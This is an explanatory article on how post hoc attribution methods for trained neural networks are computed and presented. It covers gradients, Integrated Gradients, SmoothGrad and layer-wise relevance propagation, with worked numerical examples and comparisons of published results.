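# How post hoc explanations of trained neural networks are generated and presented

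## The stages between a trained model and an explanation

A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give some typical uses. A clinician may use one to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to look for the misleading detail behind an error. A lender in the United States who turns down a loan application must give the applicant the principal reasons, whatever kind of model produced the score.

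A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer produces the result, such as a price or a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, so the same input always gives the same output, and anyone who has the weights can write down every multiplication in between.

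Writing out a deep network's calculations explains very little. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, gives two reasons: the computation through the layers is too long to follow, and the inputs are often tiny things, such as pixels, that mean little on their own. A short formula that uses age, heart rate and weight has neither problem. People who want to understand a deep network therefore have to do extra analysis after training, which is all "post hoc" means. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, add that the aim is a "functional" understanding of how the output depends on the input, not an account of the network's internal mechanism.

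Such an account can concern one prediction or the whole model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, call the first kind local and give one patient's diagnosis as an example; a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across an entire dataset. The two can easily differ, since a feature that matters a great deal on average may play no part in a particular case. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did both. For the global view they held the weights fixed, started from a blank image and adjusted its pixels until the score for one class was high, which gave them a picture of the class as the network had learned it, tied to no photograph. For the local view they took a real photograph and ranked its pixels by their influence on the score. (The vocabulary is not uniform. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards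 better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use "local" and "global" for two ways of scoring the inputs to a single prediction, so both of their kinds are local in the usual sense.)

Most local explanations are attributions, which score each input feature by how much it contributed to a chosen output. An attribution for an image is called a saliency map when it is displayed as a picture. Other post hoc explanations include counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output; example-based explanations, which point to similar cases; and concept-based explanations, which use ideas that people already have, such as "necrosis" in a tissue slide.

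### From a photograph to a heatmap

Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Its tutorial *Model Interpretation for Pretrained Deep Learning Models* follows one photograph of a swan from input to heatmap and shows every setting, including a few unusual ones. The model is ResNet-18, a pretrained classifier that sorts pictures into the thousand categories of ImageNet. The software crops the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its three colour channels, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. The network's top prediction is "goose", with a probability of 0.457.

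Explaining a trained model's answer with a heatmap takes seven stages: choosing the output to explain, choosing the pieces of input to score, choosing a baseline if the method needs one, querying or differentiating the model, condensing the results into one score per piece, processing those scores, and displaying them.

The target output is the single number that the explanation accounts for. The network produces a thousand numbers, so the first decision is which class's output to explain. According to Ancona and colleagues, the usual target is the output for the correct class, while Captum's developers use the predicted class. The choice makes no difference for most photographs, but it matters here because the predicted class, "goose", is wrong. The heatmaps explain the "goose" output, and explaining the output for the bird's correct class would require a different target.

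The second decision is less visible and more contentious. The last layer gives each class c a raw score z_c, which can be any number. A final step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_n))

Captum's developers apply the softmax to print the 0.457, but they run the attribution methods on the network without it. The heatmaps therefore explain the raw score for "goose", not the 0.457. This is common practice. The R attribution package innsight also leaves out the last activation by default, according to its *In-depth explanation*.

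Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that the choice between explaining a raw score and explaining a probability can matter a lot. Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose that a patch of water in the photograph raises the raw scores of all thousand classes by 3. An explanation of the raw goose score attributes 3 to the water, while an explanation of the goose probability attributes nothing to it. Two networks can also produce the same probabilities around a given input but have very different raw-score gradients, so their saliency maps differ even though their behaviour is the same. Lerma and Lucas conclude that the probability is generally the better target.

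There are two arguments for explaining the raw score instead of the probability. First, the probability of "goose" can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores for their class pictures to keep the procedure on the class in question. They also tried probabilities, but the pictures were less clear. Second, the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes where the model is most certain. The slope of a probability with respect to its own raw score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 when p is 0.457 but about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Lerma and Lucas accept the second argument for methods that take a single gradient at the input, such as Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers.

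*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's raw-score map and the raw-score map of every other class. Explaining the raw score therefore shows what supports "goose", while explaining the probability shows what supports "goose" over the other classes. Explaining the probability is closer to what most people mean when they ask why the model said "goose", but neither is a mistake, and the choice remains in dispute.

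The next choice is the feature unit, the piece of input that gets one score. For a photograph the obvious unit is the pixel, but each pixel enters the network as three numbers, so a method has to reduce three values to one. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest of the three gradient magnitudes, while Montavon and colleagues add up the three relevance scores. Larger units are also common. In the swan tutorial, one method covers up a square of 15 by 15 pixels at a time, and a second run uses squares of 60 by 60. Other methods first divide the image into segments of similar colour and then score each segment.

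Many methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of a feature. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defends this requirement by analogy, noting that people assign blame by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. For object recognition, it proposes an all-black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, including an all-zero input, the average of the data, a random sample from the training set and a blurred copy of the image.

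A black baseline and a baseline of zero can be different things even when they look the same in code. In the swan tutorial, the developers describe the baseline for one method as black, but they don't pass a baseline to that method, so the library uses zero by default. The rescaling step has already subtracted the average colour from every pixel, so zero represents a medium grey. A black pixel would have a value of about −2.1 in the red channel. For another method in the same tutorial, the developers correctly describe zero as grey.

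When a method uses a baseline, one can require its scores to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and also "summation to delta" or "efficiency". Sundararajan and colleagues regard it as a basic check that the scores account for the output, most clearly needed when someone uses the output as a number, such as an insurance premium that a model computes from credit data. If the output at the baseline is close to zero, the scores add up to roughly the output itself. Some methods require neither a baseline nor completeness. A plain gradient, for example, is computed without a baseline, and its entries need not add up to the output.

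Only the fourth stage uses the model, and there are two basic ways to do it. The first is to change the input, run the network again and record how the target output changes. Moving the 15-pixel square across the swan photograph in steps of eight pixels takes more than seven hundred runs. The second is to work backwards from the output. A single backward pass gives the slope of the target with respect to all 150,528 input numbers at once, which is why Simonyan and colleagues could call their maps extremely quick to compute. Methods that average slopes over many inputs need an intermediate amount of computation; the tutorial uses 200 steps for one of them.

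Innani, You and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that querying works on any model that accepts inputs, including a vendor's system whose weights are secret. Working backwards requires access to the model's internals, and sometimes much more. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, needs a rule for every layer. Captum's default rules do not suit ResNet, so the developers switch to VGG16 in their tutorial and keep "goose" as the target. The tutorial's last heatmaps therefore explain a different model from the one that predicted "goose" with a score of 0.457.

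The software must then turn the raw results into one score per unit. If the method used overlapping squares, several of them covered each pixel, so the software must merge several drops in the output into one number. If the method produced many slopes, the software averages them. A method that works on a hidden layer produces a coarse grid, which the software has to stretch to the size of the photograph, as PyTorch's *Model Understanding with Captum* (2021) demonstrates on a picture of a cat.

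Post-processing is everything done to the scores after that and before display. For the first swan heatmap, the developers keep only the positive scores and cap the most extreme values. For another heatmap, they add random noise to the photograph ten times and average the squared scores. Squaring removes the difference between evidence for "goose" and evidence against it. After post-processing, scores that satisfied completeness when the method computed them generally no longer do. The last stage is the display, here a scale from white to black next to the photograph, and it is the only stage most readers see.

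### Table rows and generated text

The same stages apply to other kinds of input, with different decisions at each.

| Stage | Photograph | Row of a table | Text from a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target output | Raw score or probability of one class | Score behind the decision | Log-probability of the generated text |
| Feature unit | Pixel, square or segment | Column | Word or word piece |
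| Baseline | Grey, black or blurred image | Average row, or a sample of rows | Prompt without the word, or with a placeholder |
| Query or differentiate | Cover regions, or run backwards | Replace column values, or run backwards | Rerun on altered prompts, or run backwards |
| Condense | Merge overlapping regions | Average over replacement values | Combine effects over the generated words |
| Post-process | Merge colour channels, cap extremes | Rank columns | Add word pieces up into words |
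| Display | Heatmap | Bar chart or list of reasons | Highlighted words |

A row of a table is the easier case because it has few columns and each already has a meaning. Choosing a baseline takes more thought, because a row of zeros describes an unusual loan applicant, with no income and no debts, rather than the absence of an applicant. US lenders must also fit the explanation into a short notice. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's proposal, which compares possible notices of a fixed length by the average contribution of the reasons in them.

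Language models make several stages harder. A language model produces text one word piece at a time and gives each piece a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is a convenient target to explain. Word pieces are awkward units to score, however. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gives the example of a blood pressure reading, 68/40, which the software splits into several pieces before the model receives it. The study scores whole words because it compares models that split text in three incompatible ways. Removing a word also causes problems. Deleting it leaves natural text but shifts everything after it, while replacing it with a placeholder keeps the positions but adds a symbol that was absent from the main training of models of this type.

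### Which input deserves the credit

All this still leaves open what a score should measure, and a very small function is enough to show the difficulty. Take

f(x1, x2) = max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5)

which is a network with a single neuron, and give it the input (1, 4). The sum is 3 + 4 − 5, so the output is 2. At (0, 0) the sum is −5, the max cuts it off, and the output is 0. With (0, 0) as the baseline, completeness demands two scores that add up to 2.

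Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided between the two inputs. The first input has the larger weight, so a small change in it moves the output three times as far. The second input supplies the larger term, 4 against 3. Neither gets the output above zero without the other, which might suggest an even split. The −5 belongs to neither input, although it cancels most of what they supply together. Every attribution method has to divide the total somehow, and the main methods do so according to three different views.

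On the first view, a score measures sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the input changed a little. Montavon and colleagues observe that for a car detector, this shows what makes the image more or less a car, rather than what makes it a car. The latter question motivates another view, on which a score measures relevance. To compute relevance, the whole output value is passed back through the network, with each neuron's share divided among the neurons that fed it, until all of it has reached the input. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the goal as explaining what made the function reach its value instead of zero.

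In the removal view, an explanation compares the model's output with and without a piece of the input. Covert and colleagues fit 26 existing methods under this heading. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise the effect. Covert and colleagues also connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way of looking for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike except in one respect.

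An example from Ancona and colleagues shows how far sensitivity can diverge from the other two. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. If the person puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000. The next dollar should go into the second investment, because it returns $10 there and only $1.05 in the first. But the first investment accounts for $105,000 of the capital. Both answers are correct, although they rank the investments in opposite order. Someone who wants to change an outcome needs to know the effect of the next dollar, while someone who has to justify an outcome usually needs to know how much each investment contributed.

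Relevance and removal agree in this example only because the model is linear. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the five methods they compare (four that work backwards and one that removes inputs) all give the same scores. The scores can differ only if the model has a nonlinear step, such as the max in the two-input function. Deep networks have such a step at almost every layer, so in practice the methods usually disagree.

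When methods disagree, the natural standard is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A heatmap that highlights a goose's beak is plausible. But if the network recognises geese by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will highlight the water, and it will look wrong to anyone who expects a beak. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people will act on it.

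Researchers largely agree on this definition but much less on how to test for it. Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of three established tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open problem, because the process behind an answer cannot be observed directly and every test relies on a proxy.

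Some researchers think post hoc explanation starts too late. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building interpretability into training, because ordinary training optimises only for prediction and doesn't guarantee that a post hoc method will succeed, though it may on a given model. Most networks now in use come from ordinary training, however, and a hospital or bank that relies on one of them needs an explanation of that network.

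## Explaining with gradients

On the sensitivity view, a feature matters if a small change in it changes the output. Simonyan and colleagues begin with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is simply its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one photograph a linear function approximates it:

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here S_c is the raw score for class c, I is the image written as a list of numbers, and w is the gradient, which holds the slope of the score with respect to each number. A large entry in w marks a pixel where a slight change would move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and to some extent they do. After they added a colour-segmentation step, their maps located objects in a 2013 contest with an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, although their network had been trained only on image labels,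 not on object positions.

### One backward pass

One way to measure a slope is to nudge one input number, run the network again and see how far the score moves. Doing this for every input number in the swan photograph would take 150,528 extra runs. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes together. The software runs the network forward and stores the value of every neuron, then works back from the output one layer at a time. A neuron's slope is a sum over the neurons it feeds, each adding its own slope times the connecting weight. Any neuron that the max has set to zero adds nothing. All the inputs share the later layers, so the software needs to work back through those layers only once.

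In the two-input example, f(x1, x2) = max(0, 3·x1 + x2 − 5) at (1, 4), the sum inside the max is positive, so a small change in the sum changes the output by the same amount. The gradient is the pair of weights, (3, 1), which is larger for the first input. If the sum were negative, the gradient would be (0, 0).

Gradients take little time to compute. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed a language model on one graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 seconds for the backward pass. The backward pass was faster because they skipped the gradients for the weights, which only training needs. According to Bau, researchers developed gradient methods because covering an image patch by patch is slow.

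### Multiplying by the input

The simplest way to turn a slope into a contribution is to multiply it by the value of its input:

score_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model without a constant term, the estimate is exact and the scores add up to the output.

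In the two-input example the scores are (3, 4), so the second input now scores higher. The scores add up to 7, while the output is 2, because they leave out the constant −5. They are also poor estimates of the effect of removing an input. Setting either input to zero on its own lowers the output by 2, to 0, whereas the scores imply falls of 3 and 4. This is because the linear approximation continues below 0, while the max keeps the function at 0.

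Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying the gradient by the input image prevents any pixel with the value 0 from showing up in the map. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, even if the classifier identifies it correctly. They add that some of the crispness of these maps may come from the photograph itself, since an edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none.

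### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Both methods use the slope at a single point, which can be zero even for a feature that plainly matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x is the only possible cause. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and multiplying it by the input still gives zero. This problem, called saturation, can easily happen in a classifier when the input contains more evidence than the prediction needs.

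Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a sequence that the network classified correctly, gradient times input missed GATA altogether, while DeepLIFT, their own layer-by-layer method, found both patterns.

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂f/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1

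In practice, the software makes evenly spaced blends of the baseline and the input, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline. For the saturated function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the difference is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the function's output.

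For the two-input example with the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, 4α). The sum inside the max is 7α − 5, which is positive only when α is above 5/7. The neuron is therefore active on the last 2/7 of the path, where the gradient is (3, 1), so the average gradient is (6/7, 2/7). Multiplying by the differences from the baseline, 1 and 4, gives the scores (6/7, 8/7), which add up to the output, 2. The second input gets the larger score, as it did with gradient times input, whereas the plain gradient scored the first input much higher.

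Integrated Gradients still has the black-ball problem in a new form, because a feature whose value equals the baseline gets a score of exactly zero, whatever its slope. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) shows a photograph of black jets in which Integrated Gradients, with an all-black baseline, scores the jets as unimportant.

### The axioms

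Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms to justify choosing this formula over other averages, because no empirical test they could think of could separate the effects of a poor attribution, a misbehaving model and the strangeness of the altered images in the test. Besides completeness, they ask for the following properties.

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.
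- Dummy: a feature that the function doesn't depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however their weights differ.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: features that are interchangeable in the function, with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, get equal scores.

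The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the saturated function shows. Integrated Gradients satisfies all of these properties. Integrating along any other route from baseline to input also satisfies them, except for symmetry, which singles out the straight line. The scores can depend heavily on the route. In the two-input example, raising x1 to 1 first and then x2 to 4 gives the scores (0, 2), because the output only starts to rise during the second leg. Raising x2 first gives (2, 0). Both pairs satisfy completeness, but they credit the whole change in output to different inputs.

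The formula for Integrated Gradients is older than deep learning. Economists know it as the Aumann–Shapley method for dividing a project's cost among its users. Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that the axioms single out path methods and, among those, the one that uses the straight path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in some class that satisfies a particular set of axioms.

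The mathematical case for Integrated Gradients is sound, but it depends on accepting the axioms and the class of methods. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, since x1 is the smaller value all along the path. Switching the inputs on one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

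### How many steps

A computer can't average over infinitely many points, so it uses a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking how far the sum of the scores is from what completeness requires, and using more steps if the gap is too large. In the two-input example, the scores should add up to 2. They add up to 2.8 with five steps, 2.1 with ten, and 2.03 with a hundred.

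*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that this gap is exactly the numerical error in the integral, so it is a good check on the arithmetic only. The gap can be zero even if the baseline is poor, and errors in individual scores can cancel in the total. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026), a study of porous crystals, is a useful example because it also compares the individual scores at different step counts. With 256 steps, between 96% and 99% of its attributions had a gap of at most 5%, and with 512 steps more than 99% did.

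Language models tend to need more steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tested nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps and chose 500 for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 steps for most of them and 2,048 for five. This took a lot of computation, with 73,216 gradient evaluations in total.

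### Noisy maps

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Those pixels might really matter to the network, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle came from meaningless local variation in the slopes. They moved gradually from one image to a slightly altered copy that looks identical to a person and that the network still classified correctly. The slopes for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. The slope at one exact point therefore depends partly on arbitrary details of the input, and a local average should be more informative.

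SmoothGrad computes that average by adding random noise to the image n times and averaging the n gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of the gradients at x + noise_1, …, x + noise_n

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change with more than 50 copies. The procedure also works on top of other gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients. They judged the maps by eye, and in a random sample of 200 images the smoothed maps looked more coherent than those from plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that the sharpening could have some other cause.

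Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) propose a different explanation in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, which is that networks fail to filter out irrelevant detail during the forward pass. They replaced the top left corner of every training image with a patch of random pixels, which are useless for classification. The trained network was about as accurate as before, but its gradient maps still highlighted the patch. Kim and colleagues call such maps untruthful, which seems too strong. The gradient correctly shows that changing those pixels would change the score, and it misleads only readers who take the map as a list of what the decision was based on.

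RectGrad continues the backward pass only through neurons where the product of activation and gradient exceeds a threshold. This produces much cleaner maps, but they are no longer the derivative of any particular function. They also depend on the threshold, so in photographs of a butterfly, a moderate threshold keeps both the flowers and the insect, while a strict one leaves mainly the spots on its wing.

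SmoothGrad also has limits. Some noisy copies contain values that no real image could have, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these copies add noise to the map they are meant to clean. A smoother map may also rank pixels less well. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) revealed an image's pixels from the highest score to the lowest and measured how quickly the network's confidence rose. SmoothGrad came last of six methods on all six networks tested. The test favors methods that estimate contributions over SmoothGrad, which estimates slopes, but the result is still a reason not to judge maps by how they look.

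In the two-input example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 switches the neuron off in about a quarter of the copies, which scales both slopes down without changing their order.

| Method | Score for each input | Backward passes | Scores at (1, 4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Slope at the input | 1 | (3, 1) | 4 |
| Gradient times input | Slope × value | 1 | (3, 4) | 7 |
| SmoothGrad | Average slope over noisy copies | About 50 | (2.2, 0.7) | 2.9 |
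| Integrated Gradients | Average slope along the path × difference from baseline | 20 to 2,000 | (6/7, 8/7) | 2 |

### Better paths

Integrated Gradients also averages many slopes, but some noise remains. Myana and colleagues attribute it to training, which rewards correct outputs but doesn't directly constrain the slopes with respect to the input. Many methods try to avoid the noise by changing the path. According to the survey in *FRInGe* (2026), Guided Integrated Gradients changes the features with small slopes first, Blur Integrated Gradients goes from a blurred image to a sharp one, and another method uses a generative model to keep every intermediate image realistic. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim and Lee (2026) add the broad structure of the image first and the fine detail last.

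Salek and Enguehard give the clearest example of how integrating along a straight line can produce misleading scores. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. Its output is nearly flat except at the boundary between the crescents, so points well inside the same crescent should get similar scores. For some of these points, Integrated Gradients instead gave one coordinate a large positive score and the other a large negative one. The two scores cancel in the total, so checking completeness doesn't reveal the problem. The affected points are those whose straight path lies mostly in the steep region.

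To fix this, they bend the path away from steep regions. On 100 photographs, they covered the highest-scoring pixels and recorded the drop in the predicted probability. The new method scored 0.27 and Integrated Gradients 0.21, but they give no confidence intervals. The new method also took about 840 seconds per image instead of one. Gradient times input, which needs only a single backward pass, also scored 0.21, so the straight path did no better than that on these photographs.

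Other work keeps the straight path and changes the weight of each point on it. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives less weight to gradients near the baseline and proves that this lowers the variance, assuming that the noise at different points is uncorrelated. However, uneven weights generally break completeness. If the weight grows steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, the scores in the two-input example add up to 12/7 instead of 2.

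Myana and colleagues avoid that by dividing up the output itself. At each step along the path, they split the change in the output among the features, giving larger shares to features with larger squared slopes. A temperature setting controls how evenly they split it. The shares always add up to one, so completeness still holds. Across their experiments, their attributions were on average about 47 times more stable under tiny changes to the input than those of the next-best method, but the lead on fidelity tests was just 0.44%.

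Stability is easy to get by giving up information, since a map that gives every pixel the same score is perfectly stable. The formula gives a small share to features the network ignores, which violates the dummy axiom, and it measures something different from Integrated Gradients. With the temperature that Myana and colleagues found effective for image networks, the two-input example gets scores of about (1.87, 0.13), so the first input again scores far higher than the second.

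### Gradients for language models

A language model receives each word piece as an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and the gradient has one entry for each number. *ABLE* (2026) multiplies each entry by its corresponding number and adds up the products for each word piece, which is gradient times input for text. It uses the gradient of the log-probability of a whole answer, which takes one forward and one backward pass to compute. Liu and colleagues instead use the length of the gradient vector, which shows how strongly a word piece could influence the output but not in which direction.

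The straight path is harder to defend for text. A half-dark photograph is still a photograph, but a sentence whose embeddings have all shrunk towards zero corresponds to no text. Liu and colleagues found that gradients near the zero baseline were large and fell almost entirely on the earliest word pieces, whatever their meaning, because of a known quirk in how such models distribute attention. These gradients dominated the average. In one sentence, the plain gradient attributed the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while Integrated Gradients obscured that word by giving more weight to the opening of the sentence.

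Liu and colleagues also compared gradient times input with Integrated Gradients on six models and two tasks. They blanked out the highest-scoring word pieces and measured how far the probability of the correct next one fell. Gradient times input did clearly better in six of the twelve combinations, clearly worse in one, and about the same in the other five. Two details weaken this result. They used only 20 steps for Integrated Gradients, far fewer than the 500 that *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found necessary for Llama, so numerical error may explain some of the gap. They also blanked out word pieces by replacing them with zeros, the same unnatural input they object to in the baseline, though they repeated the test with a padding symbol.

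Two of the proposed variants measure how far each word piece could shift the model's whole set of next-word probabilities, or its overall confidence, without singling out one word. The better of the two beat the best established method in ten of the twelve combinations, which is surprising because the test scores the probability of one particular word.

Some models have a more natural baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies Integrated Gradients to a model trained to fill in hidden words, and uses the placeholder for a hidden word as the baseline. The model learned to treat this placeholder as missing information, whereas an ordinary left-to-right model never learns to treat a zero vector that way. Blends of the placeholder and a real word are still artificial, but both ends of the path are inputs that occurred in training.

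Long answers are also difficult to explain because a model that reasons in writing takes its own earlier words as input, so a word in the prompt can affect the conclusion through the steps in between. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, point out that scoring the prompt directly against the conclusion misses this indirect influence. They build a graph of how each generated piece depends on the prompt and on everything generated before it, then add up the influence along all the paths. This improved average faithfulness scores by up to 40%.

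For reasoning models, the choice of gradient method may matter less than the choice of which parts of the computation it connects. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) used gradients to find which steps in a chain of reasoning influence which others. The plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients gave similar results, but the paper used only five integration steps for Integrated Gradients, so its results were unlikely to differ much.

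## Explaining through the network's layers

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. The relevance view instead holds that an explanation should use the layers as well as the relation between input and output. The intermediate values computed in the layers show where the evidence for "goose" arose: which pixels drove the neurons that respond to feathers or water, and how much those neurons added to the score.

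### Passing the score back

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known method of this kind, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The software runs the network forward once and stores the value of every neuron. It sets the output neuron's relevance equal to the output, then divides that relevance among the neurons in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron feeds several others, its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The software repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

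A neuron i with value x_i contributes x_i · w_ij to neuron j. The total at neuron j, before the max, is z_j, which also includes a constant called the bias. The basic rule is

R_i = the sum over j of (x_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j

In the two-input example, the inputs contribute 3 and 4, the bias contributes −5, and z is 2. The relevance to pass back is also 2, so the scores are 3/2 × 2 = 3 and 4/2 × 2 = 4. The bias receives the remaining −5. The total is 2 only if it includes the bias's share, which a heatmap has no place to show.

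Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be spread over the inputs. Spreading it evenly gives (0.5, 1.5). *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) also mentions leaving the bias out of the rule. This splits the 2 between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 4, giving (6/7, 8/7), so the first input's share rises from 0.5 to about 0.86.

LRP is a family of rules, because Bach and colleagues define it by the requirement that each layer's relevance add up to the same total. They show that this requirement is weak on its own, since a rule can satisfy it and still give every input the same sign as the output. Evidence against the class "goose" would then count as evidence for it.

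Gradient times input also gave the pair (3, 4), and this is no coincidence. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that the original rules are equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) adds that both use an implicit baseline of zero. For networks built from the max function, then, applying the basic rule layer by layer gives the same explanation as gradient times input.

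This means the basic rule's scores can jump suddenly, as gradients do, which undercuts one argument for LRP. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) counts it as an advantage that LRP avoids such jumps by not relying on gradients. But if x2 falls from 4 to 2.01, the output is only 0.01 while the scores are (3, 2.01). At x2 = 2, the output reaches 0 and both scores drop to 0. Any advantage over gradients has to come from changes to the basic rule.

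### Why the rule changes from layer to layer

The basic rule also produces extreme values when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron deep inside a network has a relevance of 1 and two inputs that contribute 3 and −2.99. Its total is 0.01, so the rule passes back 300 and −299. These add up to 1, as they should, but values this large obscure everything else in the map.

The epsilon rule adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the same neuron passes back about 27.3 and −27.2. The total passed back is only 0.09 of the relevance, because the constant absorbs the rest.

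The gamma rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ · max(0, w). With γ = 0.25, the contributions become 3.75 and −2.99, and the neuron passes back 4.9 and −3.9. No relevance disappears, but the result leans towards evidence for the output. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) describes γ as trading sign balance for visual quality.

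Practitioners usually mix these rules. The documentation for the Julia-XAI software package, *LRP Rule Overview*, lists the gamma rule as common on lower layers, with a default γ of 0.25. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) also considers it suitable for the lower convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image. Many of these filters detect edges by subtracting neighbouring pixels, so positive and negative contributions often nearly cancel. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that a larger γ in these layers makes the scores more robust and brings them closer to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of adding the features. Practitioners often use the epsilon rule in higher layers and, for language models, in all the linear layers.

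*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calls the need to tune the mixture the main problem with the modified rules, because the right settings depend on the dataset. The correct explanation is normally unknown, so it is unclear what to tune the settings against.

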